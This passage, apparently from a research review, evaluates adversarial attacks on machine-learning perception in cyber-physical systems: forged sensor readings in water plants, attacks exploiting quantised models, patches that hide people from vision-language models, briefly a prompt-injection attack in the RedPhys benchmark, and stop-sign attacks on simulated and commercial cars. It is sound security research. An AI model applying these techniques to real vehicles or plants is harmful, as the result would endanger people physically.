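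Erba and colleagues demonstrated the attacks in real time on an industrial testbed, where the forged values had to arrive while a physical process was running. Their evidence is therefore more direct than most of the work on network traffic. However, the 95% figure does not necessarily apply to other plants, because it depends on how closely the readings are related and on the alarm threshold. Much of the research on these detectors uses SWaT and WADI, two small experimental water systems in Singapore, or BATADAL, a simulated water network. A large plant may have many loosely connected parts in which an intruder needs far fewer sensors.

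An intruder's chance of success can also depend heavily on which sensors they control, not only how many. Someone who controls a tank's level sensor and both flow meters can make the forged readings fully consistent with each other, whereas forged readings from three sensors in unrelated parts of the plant can each conflict with genuine readings from related sensors. A tester should therefore choose sensors that a single intrusion would expose, such as all those connected to one controller, rather than pick them at random. The tester also needs to record the real level in the tank, because forged readings that the controller uses can change the process over time, even if the detector raises no alarm.

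## Compressed classifiers and vision-language models on devices

Laboratories usually attack a full-size classifier, but many devices lack the memory or storage for one. Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, give the example of a common microcontroller with at most 384 kilobytes of working memory and 2 megabytes of storage. Manufacturers therefore compress the model before shipping it, and a robustness figure measured on the original may not hold for the compressed version.

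Quantisation stores each number in fewer bits, often 8 instead of 32, which cuts the model to a quarter of its size. Pruning sets the least important weights to zero, so that software can compress or skip them. Distillation trains a small "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher". (Defensive distillation uses similar training, but to resist attacks and not to save space.)

### What rounding does to a perturbation

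For a value x between 0 and 1 and a width of n bits, a common quantisation rule is

Q(x) = round((2ⁿ − 1) · x) / (2ⁿ − 1)

With 2 bits, values can round only to 0, 0.333, 0.667 or 1. Suppose that an attack adds 0.05 to two values inside the network. The first rises from 0.40 to 0.45, and since both of these round to 0.333, the perturbation disappears. The second rises from 0.48, which rounds to 0.333, to 0.53, which rounds to 0.667, so rounding makes the perturbation nearly seven times larger. With 8 bits, both values change by about 0.051, so rounding hardly affects a perturbation of this size.

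If the values are spread evenly, about 15% of them jump to the next level at 2 bits and the rest don't change, so the average change is still 0.05. A single rounding step therefore doesn't weaken the perturbation on average, and an attacker can search for inputs that push values over a rounding threshold. In whole networks, the effect depends on the perturbation's size. In *David and Goliath*, Costa and Pinto (2024) tested three image classifiers built for microcontrollers and found that quantisation dampened small perturbations but could amplify larger ones.

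### Why quantisation can look protective

A rounding function is flat except at its jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Heavy quantisation can therefore cause gradient masking, as *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) explains. Testers can get around this with a straight-through estimator, which rounds as usual when computing the output but treats the rounding function as a straight line when computing the gradient. They can also use an attack that needs no gradient.

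Bernhard and colleagues attacked networks that use very few bits per number, with both gradient-based and gradient-free methods. They concluded that quantisation gives no robust protection and causes severe gradient masking. *Defensive Quantization* (2019) examined an earlier claim that 2-bit quantisation improves robustness. The quantised model had 71.03% accuracy under a white-box attack but only 61.57% under a black-box attack, which is a warning sign of masking. When the researchers replaced the model's tanh function, which flattens out for large inputs, with a simpler function, accuracy fell to 48.90% under the white-box attack and 59.44% under the black-box attack. Most of the masking therefore came from the tanh function rather than the rounding.

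Costa and Pinto are more favourable to quantisation. In their tests, 8-bit models were generally more robust than 16-bit ones, which were more robust than the 32-bit originals. They attribute this to a greater average distance between the inputs and the decision boundary, where the label changes. But a tester can only estimate this distance from the smallest change that an attack finds, and coarse rounding makes the search harder. If the model's score has only 256 possible values, a slightly better perturbation may not change it, and an attack that relies on scores can't detect the improvement.

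They also point out that testers cannrun an ordinary white-box attack directly on these models. The microcontroller format splits each number's bits between the whole and fractional parts differently from layer to layer, so a tester has to convert the model back to 32 bits, attack that copy and transfer the result. A "white-box" figure for such a device is therefore a transfer result, and it probably overstates the model's robustness.

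Researchers disagree about how well adversarial examples transfer between full-precision and quantised models. Costa and Pinto, like Bernhard and colleagues, found that the examples transferred poorly, partly because rounding moves the altered values and partly because the two models' gradients point in different directions. *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, however, describes transfer attacks as often more successful against quantised models than against full-precision ones. The choice of attack may explain some of the disagreement. Bernhard and colleagues included a Carlini-Wagner attack that stops as soon as the label changes, so a slight shift in the altered values can change it back. PGD usually keeps raising the loss after that point, which leaves more margin.

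### Fooling the device but not the original

In *A Tale of Two Models*, Hao, Awatramani and colleagues (2022) built an attack that exploits differences between a model and its quantised version. They first compared three image classifiers with their 8-bit versions. The accuracy of one, a ResNet50, fell only from 72.1% to 70.1%. But there were 1,510 photographs that only the original classified correctly and 925 that only the quantised version did, together 8.1% of the test set. Most of these differences don't show up in average accuracy because they partly cancel out.

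Their attack, DIVA, looks for an altered image x′ with correct label y that will

maximise P_original(y | x′) − c · P_device(y | x′)

The first term keeps the original model confident in the correct label, and the second lowers the device model's confidence in it. The constant c, normally 1, sets the balance between the two terms. The search uses PGD with 20 steps and limits the change to each pixel to 8/255.

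An attack counted as successful only if the device model was wrong and the original was still right. Ordinary PGD succeeded on 30.2–50.9% of images, because most of the images that fooled the quantised model also fooled the original. With white-box access to both models, DIVA succeeded on 92.3–97%. Someone who buys the device may be able to extract only the quantised model, so Hao and colleagues also trained a full-precision surrogate to imitate it, and DIVA still succeeded on 71.1–96.2% of images. Without access to the internals of either model, it succeeded on 30.3–77.2%. Against pruned models, the white-box attack succeeded on at least 97.8%.

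This matters most when a company investigates a failure. Hao and colleagues note that operators usually validate and debug with the original model, because they may have thousands of compressed versions for different chips. If a customer sends in a photograph that fooled a camera's compressed model, the original will classify it correctly, and the company may conclude that nothing is wrong.

Testing the quantised version matters less for a general judgement on an undefended model. PGD fooled the three quantised models on more than 98% of images, and undefended originals typically do no better, so a test of the original would already have revealed the weakness to the manufacturer. Adversarial training reduces the difference between the versions but doesn't eliminate it. On an adversarially trained ResNet50, DIVA with c = 5 fooled the quantised version but not the original on 12.8% of images,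 compared with 10.5% for PGD. A check that used only the original would therefore miss about one DIVA attack in eight.

Hao and colleagues also converted a face-recognition model to the 8-bit format that phones use and tested it on a device with an AArch64 processor, the type found in iPhones. The original and converted models were 99.4% and 99.0% accurate, yet white-box DIVA had a 98% success rate. The phone software does not provide gradients, so the researchers took them from a simulated 8-bit version, and the attack still worked after the conversion. The inputs were image files, so the experiment did not test whether the attack works through a camera.

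### A small radio classifier with a robust teacher

Adversarial training also tends to work less well on small networks. In *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices*, Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025) studied this in classifiers that identify a radio signal's modulation. Their large network has 801,675 parameters, which would take about 3.2 megabytes at 32 bits each, too much for the microcontroller described earlier. Their small one has 230,699 and would take about 0.9 megabytes. After adversarial training, the large network was 63.1% accurate and the small one 50.79% under a PGD attack whose perturbation had a tenth of the noise power, or a hundredth of the signal power.

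Both networks are transformers, which compute an attention map, a table of how strongly each part of the signal influences each other part. Earlier robust distillation methods had taught the student to copy the teacher's outputs. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues make it copy the attention maps as well as learn the correct labels, using adversarial examples for both:

loss = cross-entropy on altered signals + Σ ‖teacher's map − student's map‖

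The student's accuracy under the same attack rose to about 63%, roughly the same as the large network's and about 26 points higher than that of a small network without any defence. The method also beat plain adversarial training by 19.0 and 9.6 percentage points on data from two kinds of simulated fading channel.

The PGD attack may have been weaker against the student than against the other two networks. The average gradient size was 0.015 for the student, 0.039 for the network with plain adversarial training and 0.066 for the undefended one. The researchers take this as evidence that the student is less sensitive to perturbations, which may well be right. But their attack, as printed, takes steps in proportion to the gradient, while standard PGD uses only its sign. With the same step size, their attack would therefore adjust the perturbation more slowly against the student. The student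 kept at least 80.0% accuracy under attacks transferred from other networks, so there is no sign of complete gradient masking, but a gradient-free attack would be a better check.

In this threat model, the transmitter alters its own signal to stop an eavesdropper from identifying the modulation. This avoids the problem of synchronising the perturbation with the signal in radio attacks, because the two are sent together. However, the white-box attack computes the perturbation from the received signal, which includes noise that the transmitter could not know in advance. The experiments ran on a desktop graphics card, and the claim about low-power devices is based on the number of parameters. An 8-bit version of the student model would need its own test.

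### Patches against vision-language models

Some newer devices use a vision-language model, which takes an image and a written request and answers in text. Asked to find a person, the model can answer with the coordinates of a box, so it can replace an object detector. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Luo and Yuan, October 2026) compared six detectors with five vision-language models small enough for devices, with at most 4 billion parameters.

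They optimised a separate patch for each model with white-box access, using random rotations and brightness changes, and pasted it onto the centre of the person in each image. The patch was half as wide as the shorter side of the box around the person. As a control, they first pasted a plain grey patch of the same size and kept only the images in which the model still found the person. An attack succeeded if the model then predicted no box that overlapped the person well enough when the adversarial patch was used.

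The table shows how often each model gave no box or put a box in the wrong place. The first two columns of numbers cover 331 images similar to those used to design the patches. The other two cover Waymo street scenes, which were not used in the design.

| Model | Type | No box | Wrong box | No box, Waymo | Wrong box, Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | Detector | 72.8% | 5.5% | 81.5% | 4.6% |
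| GDINO-Tiny | Detector with text request | 49.4% | 14.2% | 8.8% | 53.3% |
| YOLO-World | Detector with text request | 15.6% | 2.5% | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| InternVL3-2B | Vision-language, box marker | 56.7% | 1.0% | 4.6% | 30.8% |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | Vision-language, box marker | 53.4% | 1.9% | 8.9% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Vision-language, free text | 0.0% | 20.2% | 0.0% | 39.7% |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | Vision-language, free text | 0.0% | 14.3% | 0.0% | 5.8% |
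| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | Vision-language, free text | 0.7% | 8.4% | 0.0% | 9.6% |

Much of this pattern comes from how each model formats its answer. InternVL3 and PaliGemma 2 begin each box with a special marker, so a patch that makes the marker unlikely removes the whole box. The other three models write coordinates as ordinary text and nearly always produce some box, so the patch can only move it.

These three also had the lowest failure rates among the vision-language models, but that is weak evidence that they are robust, because the attack tried to suppress the box, a method suited mainly to models with a marker. An adaptive attack on a free-text model would try to move the coordinates directly. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only suppression. MiniCPM's result also depended on the wording of the request. The same patch caused failures in 9.2% of images with the original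 request and in 42.7% when the request began with "Identify" instead of "Locate".

On Waymo, InternVL3 found only 27.6% of the pedestrians even without a patch, and its attack figures cover only the 305 of 999 images that passed the grey-patch check. Its lower failure rate on Waymo therefore does not justify using it in a car.

Liang and colleagues' comparison is good evidence that replacing a detector with a vision-language model does not by itself remove the weakness to patches. They added every patch digitally, so the comparison does not show how often a person in a shirt printed with a patch would escape either model. An attacker could plausibly have white-box access to models that anyone can download, though a manufacturer may compress or retrain them first.

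### Wrong boxes that look valid

Liang and colleagues divide wrong boxes into substitution, where the box surrounds the patch, and displacement, where it surrounds neither the patch nor the person. They consider both more dangerous than a missing box, because the rest of the system receives a properly formatted answer and may have no confidence score to help detect the error.

Suppose a standing person is 200 pixels tall and 80 wide in the image, so the patch is 40 pixels wide. If the model puts its box around the patch instead of the whole person, the box is only 40 pixels tall. Software that estimates distance from height would then place someone who is 10 metres away at 50 metres. A check that the coordinates are valid and inside the image would not catch the error.

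A missing box may be harder to notice than Liang and colleagues assume. Every image in their test contained exactly one person, so an empty answer had to be wrong, whereas on a real porch or street it is usually correct. Whether a missing or a misplaced box is worse depends on how the device uses the box. The doorbell from the earlier example would still send an alert if the box were in the wrong place, so displacing it would not help a thief. But a misplaced box could send a robot towards a person it is meant to avoid. Comparing the box with depth-sensor readings or earlier frames might reveal the error.

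### Black-box tests with RedPhys

*REDPHYS* (Lou, Zheng and Zhao, 2026), first released in June, tested vision-language models without access to their internals. It used 832 questions about images of driving, robotics and other physical tasks. For each of 12 attacks, the researchers used other models to prepare one altered version of every question in advance, then showed it once to each of 13 target models. The targets range from about 7 billion to over 100 billion parameters, so most are better suited to running on a server that a device contacts over the network than on the device itself.

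The study counts any wrong answer as a successful attack, including answers the model would have got wrong anyway. The models were wrong 32.9% of the time with no attack, so the last column of the table subtracts that rate.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Wrong answers | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptInject | The written request | 64.8% | 31.9 points |
| Chain-of-Attack | Slight changes across the image | 54.6% | 21.7 points |
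| AnyAttack | Slight changes across the image, made in one pass | 49.9% | 17.0 points |
| FigStep | A second image containing misleading text | 49.4% | 16.5 points |
| ImageMix | A visible blend with another image | 44.8% | 11.9 points |
| PhysPatch | Slight changes in selected regions | 33.0% | 0.1 points |

Most of these attacks need more access than a person in front of a camera would have. PromptInject requires control of the request, FigStep adds a file, and several others alter the whole image after the camera has taken it. PhysPatch was meant to represent a printed patch and had almost no effect. However, it could change each pixel by at most 16/255, far less than a printed patch can, so this result does not show that real patches are harmless.

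Lou and colleagues also simulated part of the process of capturing an image with a camera by rotating, resizing and brightening or darkening the altered images for one model. The share of wrong answers rose from 55.2% to 58.2% under Chain-of-Attack and fell from 49.5% to 42.2% under FOA, another attack on the whole image. They did not print the images, and they describe print-and-capture tests as future work.

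None of the three defences worked against every kind of attack. BlueSuffix, which cleans the image and rewrites the request, reduced the rate of wrong answers on nine models from 65.6% to 43.9% under PromptInject, but the rate rose slightly under FigStep, from 49.1% to 50.8%. FreqPure, which filters fine detail, lowered the rate from 48.1% to 42.4% under FOA but left it almost unchanged under PromptInject. PAD, which is designed to remove patches, made little difference to any of the five attacks in the defence tests, none of which used a patch.

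Wrong answers in RedPhys are usually as well formed as right ones, but they are not always dangerous. For the 174 driving and robot-handling questions, the researchers asked people whether the correct answers and the wrong answers that attacks aimed to produce were safe to act on, without telling them which were correct. The judges considered 73.8% of the wrong driving answers and 36.7% of the wrong robot-handling answers unsafe, compared with 5.7% of the correct answers.

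## From a wrong classification to a wrong action

An error in a car's detector passes through the tracker, planner and controller before it can affect the brakes. It often also passes through sensor fusion, which combines several sensors' findings into one list of objects. Each stage can filter out the error or make it worse.

### Stopping from 35 miles per hour

Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 35 miles per hour (15.6 metres per second), takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s². It needs

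distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

or 7.8 + 20.4 metres, about 28 in total. If an attack hides the sign only when the car is farther away than this, the car still finds the sign in time and stops. In practice it needs slightly more room, because trackers ignore brief detections. The tracker that Shen and colleagues used in their simulations processes 20 frames per second and accepts a sign after detecting it in four frames, during which the car travels another 3 metres.

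An attack that starts to work only inside the 28 metres has to make the car's tracker delete a sign it is already tracking. The same tracker deletes a sign after 40 consecutive missed detections, which takes two seconds. If the attack hid the sign completely from 28 metres onward, the tracker would delete it when the car was 3.7 metres from the stop line and still moving at 15 miles per hour. The planner in those simulations speeds the car up again once the sign is deleted, so the car would cross the line. With the setting from Baidu Apollo, which deletes a sign after six missed detections, the tracker would delete the sign before the car began to brake. A production car that keeps signs in memory until it has passed them would stop in both cases.

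A single detection restarts the count of misses. If an attack hides the sign in 90% of frames and the frames are independent, the chance of missing the sign throughout a given run of 40 frames is 1.5%, compared with 53% for a run of six. An attack with a high success rate per frame can therefore have no effect on the car. Shen and colleagues cite an estimate that even a 98% success rate may not be enough to affect tracking.

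### The PASS experiments

The 2022 survey by Shen and colleagues was the first systematic account of attacks on self-driving cars to consider whether a wrong classification leads to a wrong action. About a quarter of the work in its 53 papers tested whole systems, compared with all of the attack research on drones and 94% of that on speech and speaker recognition. One reason is that a self-driving test vehicle can cost $250,000. The researchers therefore built PASS, a platform that connects a simulated road and car to driving software with interchangeable parts.

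They used it to test three attacks that hide stop signs: RP2, SIB and ShapeShifter, a 2018 attack on the Faster R-CNN detector. The 45 scenarios combined five speeds from 10 to 30 miles per hour, three times of day and three kinds of weather. RP2 and SIB never made the car run the stop sign. ShapeShifter did so only at the lowest speed, as shown in its results for a sunny noon.

| Speed | Frames within 10 m in which the detector missed the sign | Runs in which the car crossed the stop line |
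|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 91.3% | 100% |
| 15 mph | 99.8% | 0% |
| 20 mph | 100% | 0% |
| 25 mph | 100% | 0% |
| 30 mph | 100% | 0% |

The attack was slightly less effective against the detector at 10 miles per hour, the only speed at which it worked against the car. Shen and colleagues explain that the attack can hide the sign for more consecutive frames at that speed, which gives the tracker time to delete the sign.

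SIB's designers had proposed a measure for this, the highest success rate over a run of consecutive frames, but it did not predict the outcome either. At 10 miles per hour, RP2 hid the sign for 50 consecutive frames, more than the 40 needed to delete a tracked sign, and the car still stopped. Those frames may have come at long range, before the car had begun to track the sign.

One version of the software also got the sign's position from a detailed map, and ShapeShifter failed against it even at 10 miles per hour. The map protected the car, so the result doesn't show that the camera was reliable.

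The detailed results cover only nine of the 45 scenarios. They include all five speeds at noon in sunshine, but other weather and times of day only at 25 miles per hour. Shen and colleagues could not reproduce SIB at its published strength, so they deleted detections at random to match its published success rates. The SIB result therefore shows how the software handles a given number of missed detections, without testing how the printed sign looks in the simulator.

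### Attacks designed around the braking distance

Wang, Luo and colleagues found strong evidence that these failures occurred because the attacks' designers had optimised them for the wrong distances, not because stop-sign attacks cannot affect a car. None of the attacks they first tested made their simulated car run a stop sign, so they redesigned two of them, RP2 and FTE, in two ways.

The first change is to how often each sign size is sampled during optimisation. Earlier attacks sampled sizes evenly, but an approaching car sees a small, distant sign for much longer than a large, close one. A sign of width L at distance D has size s = fL/D in the image, where f is the camera's focal length. At constant speed, the number of frames at each size is proportional to 1/s², so the sign appears at about 25 pixels in 16 times as many frames as at about 100 pixels. The new attacks sample sizes in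 these proportions.

The second change limits the attack to distances where missing the sign could prevent the stop. The nearest is the braking distance, because misses closer than that come too late to prevent the stop, provided the tracker remembers the sign for long enough. The farthest is the distance at which the detector first finds an unaltered sign.

Each cell in the table shows how often the car ran the sign in ten simulated trials. Wang, Luo and colleagues left out speeds at which the car also ran an unaltered sign.

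| Attack and detector | Speed | Original | New sizes only | New distances only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 30% | 40% | 100% |

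The average violation rate over the six rows rose from zero to about 70%. Model-level attack success rose much less. For FTE on YOLOv5, it rose from 41.0% to 62.3%, which was enough to increase violations at 35 miles per hour from none of the ten runs to all ten. The extra misses were at the distances where the car had to detect the sign.

A patch can also work at one speed but not another. The standard new patch caused no violations with YOLOv5 at 25 miles per hour, so the 10% result at that speed came from a special version with a smoothness term. The special version hid the sign better at close range, but its success rate between 20 and 25 metres was 23.8%, compared with 93.4% for the standard one. It would probably do worse at 35 miles per hour, where the car needs about 20 metres to brake.

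The original attacks failed completely partly because of how hard the car braked. In a separate test at 35 miles per hour, the original FTE patch caused no violations when the car braked at 6 m/s². At a gentler 3.4 m/s², the car ran the sign in 20% to 50% of trials, depending on the tracker's settings. Wang, Luo and colleagues give no violation rate for an unaltered sign in this test, and some of the violations may have had nothing to do with the patch, because at 3.4 m/s² the car has to start braking 36 metres away, and YOLOv5 found even the unaltered sign in only about a quarter of frames between 35 and 40 metres.

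Reaction time matters for the same reason. The researchers' braking distance of about 20 metres includes no delay. Between 20 and 25 metres, the original patch only reduced YOLOv5's detection rate from 98.7% to 88.2%. With a half-second delay, the car must detect the sign before it gets within 28 metres, and between 30 and 35 metres the patch reduced the rate from 52.3% to 3.9%. A patch that looks harmless in a simulation could well make the car miss a stop once reaction time is included.

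The failure of the original stop-sign attacks does not extend to other objects. Wang, Luo and colleagues also tested an adversarial T-shirt that hides a pedestrian from detection, using patches added digitally to real video. The original design caused collisions in 47% of simulated runs on average, and the redesigned one in 82%. They report no collision rate for ordinary clothes, so the difference between the two designs is better evidence than either figure alone.

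### One chain that reaches a collision and one that fusion stops

*How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of analysis to 121 papers on cars, ground robots and drones. It represents each attack as a graph that starts with a physical cause, such as a patch or a laser, passes through errors in the software and ends with an event such as a collision. Each step has conditions, the most important of which are how precisely the attacker controls the error, how consistently the error recurs from frame to frame, how close it is to the vehicle, and whether the vehicle is moving.

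The table follows two hiding attacks that differ mainly in what happens at fusion.

| Step | Patch hides an object from the camera | Laser hides an object from the LiDAR |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor's detector misses the object | The error must recur reliably in every frame | No condition stated |
| The object is missing from the car's final list | The car must rely on the camera alone | The LiDAR must outweigh the other sensors, and the error must recur in every frame |
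| The planner makes a wrong decision | The object must be close and the car moving | The object must be close and the car moving |
| Outcome | Collision | No collision if the camera's detection keeps the object on the list |

By their rules, an attack that succeeds in less than 90% of frames does not count as fully consistent. The results of Wang, Luo and colleagues suggest that this threshold is too strict if it applies to the car's whole approach to the sign. Their redesigned FTE patch made the car run the sign in every trial at 35 miles per hour, although YOLOv5 missed the sign in only 47.2% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. Beyond 20 metres, before the car had to brake, the miss rate was at least 93.4%.

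Fusion does not stop every attack. Some researchers have designed physical objects that both the camera and the LiDAR miss, and others have altered only the LiDAR data so that it dominates the combined result. Researchers know little about how often fusion stops ordinary single-sensor attacks, because they tested only 4 of the 59 relevant attacks on systems with fusion.

The graphs record expert judgements about what an attack requires, not how likely it is to succeed. Fifteen specialists each reviewed the graph for a paper they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated it correct or largely correct on every measure, but only 53% were satisfied with how it represented uncertainty. This is good evidence that the graphs describe the published attacks accurately, but not that the attacks would work on a car.

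### Errors that grow along the way

A tracker retains false objects as well as real ones, and software that predicts where other road users will move can then make the error more dangerous. Zhang, Luo and colleagues use a false car in LiDAR data as an example. The false car has to be close to make the victim brake hard, but injecting a convincing one within 5 metres of a modern sensor is difficult. An attacker could instead place it at medium range and move it steadily towards the victim's path. The tracker would treat it as a real moving car, and the prediction software would extrapolate its path and predict an imminent collision. The attacker would no longer have to create the false car at close range, but keeping it consistent over many frames is demanding.

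A wrong label can do similar damage even if the box around the object is correct. Zhang, Luo and colleagues took a recorded drive from the nuScenes dataset and changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker handles each type of object separately, so it started a new track for the motorcycle and deleted the car's. The new track was too short for the prediction software to use, so the system had no estimate of where a visible car was going.

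Fusion can also spread an error. In a second experiment, delaying the LiDAR data by one second made the combined detector miss a vehicle 10 metres ahead. The researchers introduced both errors directly in software, so the experiments show how sensitive the later stages are to such errors, but not that a patch or a laser could produce them.

Some production-grade software would stop such errors. Apollo uses the neural prediction model that earlier researchers attacked, but only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. It may also make no prediction for an object that is barely moving. One published attack places objects around a parked car to make the prediction software expect the car to move. Zhang, Luo and colleagues conclude that this error would not carry over into later stages of Apollo. Testing the prediction model alone would miss this protection.

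### Choosing attacks over time

Each attack described so far is meant to cause one particular error. In *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*, Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026) consider an attacker who can interfere repeatedly while the device moves from one state to another. Their example is a simplified self-driving car with six states: stopped, accelerating, lane keeping, decelerating, passing and parking. The attacker wants to stop the car as soon as possible.

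The attacker knows how the states connect but has only limited knowledge of the models used in each. In state s, an attempt to force action a succeeds with a known probability α. Otherwise the car behaves as it would have done anyway. The chance that the car moves to state s′ is therefore

α × [1 if action a leads to s′, otherwise 0] + (1 − α) × P(s′ | s)

where P(s′ | s) is the chance that the car makes this move without interference. A standard planning method then finds the best action to attempt in every state, giving more weight to reaching the target early.

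The best attack now may depend on weaknesses that matter only later. Suppose the attacker can push a lane-keeping car into decelerating or parking equally easily. Each attempt to make it stop then succeeds 20% of the time from decelerating and 50% from parking. If the car never changes state by itself, the attacker needs five attempts on average by the first route and two by the second, so it is better to aim for parking. (The paper has the attacker prefer the state with the lower success rate, apparently by mistake.)

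The planner's driving style also determines whether a detector's error helps the attacker. A car tuned for caution slows down for a false obstacle and may then stop, as the attacker wants. A car tuned to keep moving will steer around the same obstacle, so the attacker has to make several lanes look blocked.

Choi and colleagues describe this as work in progress and report no measurements on a vehicle or in a driving simulator. Their model gives each state a fixed probability of success, but a printed patch's chance of success changes every few metres as the vehicle approaches. In the model, an attempt either produces the chosen action or has no effect, whereas a real attack could also cause a different action. The framework can help testers decide which sequences of errors to test, but they still have to measure the probabilities.

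### What a simulation decides in advance

*AD²* (2026) distinguishes open-loop tests, in which the software processes recorded drives, from closed-loop tests, in which its decisions change what happens next. An open-loop test can show that the planner would have braked late, but only a closed-loop test shows whether the car then crosses the line, because braking changes the distance to the sign and therefore what the camera records. PASS and the simulations by Wang, Luo and colleagues are closed-loop, while the label and delay experiments on nuScenes are open-loop.

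Researchers can use a closed-loop simulation to isolate causes by repeating the same approach with a different tracker or braking rate and seeing whether the outcome changes. Doing this with a real car would be slow and dangerous. But the results depend on the detection errors they put into the simulation.

Shen and colleagues checked their simulator by driving past a printed ShapeShifter sign 20 times at 10 miles per hour and comparing the detector's confidence on those drives with its confidence in one simulated drive. The average correlation was 0.75, which they consider sufficient for testing such attacks. Correlation ignores constant differences, so this result supports the simulator less than it appears to. If confidence were always 0.2 higher in the simulator, the correlation would be perfect, but a score of 0.2 on the road would be 0.4 in the simulator. With this experiment's detection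 threshold of 0.3, the detector would miss the sign on the road but detect it in the simulator. Confidence also tends to change with distance in both settings, so some correlation is likely even if the simulator reproduces the patch poorly.

Wang, Luo and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring detection rates on real video, but they then deleted simulated detections at random, frame by frame. Real misses probably cluster, because the same glare or viewing angle affects neighbouring frames, so their simulation may underestimate how often an attack makes the tracker drop a sign.

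The choice of scenario also fixes conditions that can affect the result. Both groups studied a single stop sign, and neither scenario included a human driver who might brake or a car ahead that would force a stop anyway. Testing a misread speed limit in a simulator would require even more decisions about the surrounding traffic, since the same error might cause a crash on one road but have no effect on another.

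Later platforms try to rely less on simulated parts. *MetAdv* (2025) connects a closed-loop simulation to vehicle hardware and real vehicles, and includes 23 digital and 10 physical attacks. Real hardware adds actual delays and braking, but the tester still chooses the road, the speed and the software. A violation rate is therefore much more informative if the tester also reports how it changes with speed, braking rate and the tracker's memory, and how often the car fails when the sign is unaltered.

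## Tests on commercial vehicles

Outside testers cannot inspect the detector, tracker or planner in a production car, and often learn only which sign, if any, the car shows the driver. They can still drive past an altered sign and record what the car displays. Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, reported what they believed was the first successful attack of this kind.

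### One car on a test track

A team at Harman International, a car electronics company, altered speed-limit signs so that a car would read a different limit. They had no access to the car's software, so they trained their own classifier on photographs of German signs and attacked it with a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that averages over random views. A run of 3,000 steps used 32 new views at each step. A penalty on colour kept the changes grey, so a driver might take them for wear or sun damage.

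The researchers initially guessed that fewer than 5% of the signs would fool the car, so they screened about 1,500 candidates on a television to avoid printing hundreds of full-size signs. They photographed the candidates from 7 to 15 metres away, at angles of up to 45 degrees, and ran the photographs through a second classifier with a different design. A candidate passed if it fooled this classifier in more than 90% of the views in which the classifier correctly identified the unaltered sign. About 100 candidates passed, and the researchers chose some of these by eye and printed them.

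The researchers put the altered signs and some clean ones around a test track in the Negev desert. The car drove several laps at 30 to 70 kilometres per hour over several hours, while they recorded the sign reader's output from the car's internal data network. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs did so on almost every lap.

The 40% success rate applies only to signs that had passed two rounds of selection, so it is not the chance that a newly computed sign will fool a car. Even if the researchers had printed all 100 signs that passed the television test and 40% had worked, that would be 40 signs, or 2.7% of the original 1,500. Nobody knows how many of the rejected signs would also have worked. The selection is realistic, since an attacker needs only one working sign and can also screen candidates at home.

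### What one car can show

In the same year, researchers at Tencent's Keen Security Lab reported weaknesses in a Tesla. According to Morgulis and colleagues, the researchers triggered the automatic wipers by displaying noise on a screen in front of the car. They also found that the car could miss a heavily blurred lane line and that stickers on the road could create a false lane, although they had not yet demonstrated the false lane in real driving.

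Jia, Lu and colleagues, who developed the FTE attack, tested an unidentified brand-new car. They reported that hiding attacks and untargeted attacks fooled its sign reader. They explained that these attacks only have to remove a real sign's features, whereas an appearing attack has to imitate those of a particular sign well enough for an unfamiliar model to recognise them.

A test on one car can refute the claim that production systems are immune. If the same adversarial sign works lap after lap, a momentary glitch is an unlikely explanation. But ten laps in one car provide no more information about other models than one lap does, because every lap uses the same camera and software. Researchers may also be more likely to publish a test if the attack works. To estimate how common the weakness is, they have to choose the attacks in advance, try them on several models and report the attacks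 that fail as well as those that work.

### Thirty combinations on four models

Wang, Xie and colleagues ran such a test on four vehicle models from leading brands. They estimate that these represent at least 33.2% of the commercial traffic sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They used RP2, SIB and FTE because only these hiding attacks had already worked in physical tests on recognition models other than those used to build the attacks.

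The researchers built each attack against two surrogate models, the detectors YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. This gave six altered versions of the stop sign and six of the 25-mile-per-hour sign. Not every car reads both signs. The study covered 30 combinations, or six attack versions for each of five sign-reading functions, two for stop signs and three for speed limits. For each combination, they drove past the sign three times at 5 miles per hour (8 kilometres per hour), always on a sunny afternoon.

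An attack counted as a success if the car did not display the correct sign. Morgulis and colleagues had instead counted an attack as a failure if the car displayed nothing, because ignoring an altered sign is a valid response. The table shows the result under each rule for the four reactions they observed.

| Car's reaction to the altered sign | Morgulis and colleagues | Wang, Xie and colleagues |
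|---|---|---|
| Displays the correct sign | Failure | Failure |
| Displays the wrong sign chosen by the attacker | Success | Success |
| Displays nothing | Failure | Success |
| Sign reader freezes for about a minute | Success | Success |

Applying the newer rule to the 2019 results could only leave their success rate at 40% or raise it, so the definition of success does not explain why the later rate was so much lower. Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed in all three drives. The other two, both involving a stop sign and the same car, succeeded in all three. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

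Wang, Xie and colleagues conclude that some commercial systems can be much more vulnerable than research models. This is true of the two attacks that worked every time, but the other four attacks on the same car's stop-sign function failed, so the average success rate was 33%, still below 51.6%. Their results give good support to their other conclusion, that the success of FTE on one unnamed car does not generalise.

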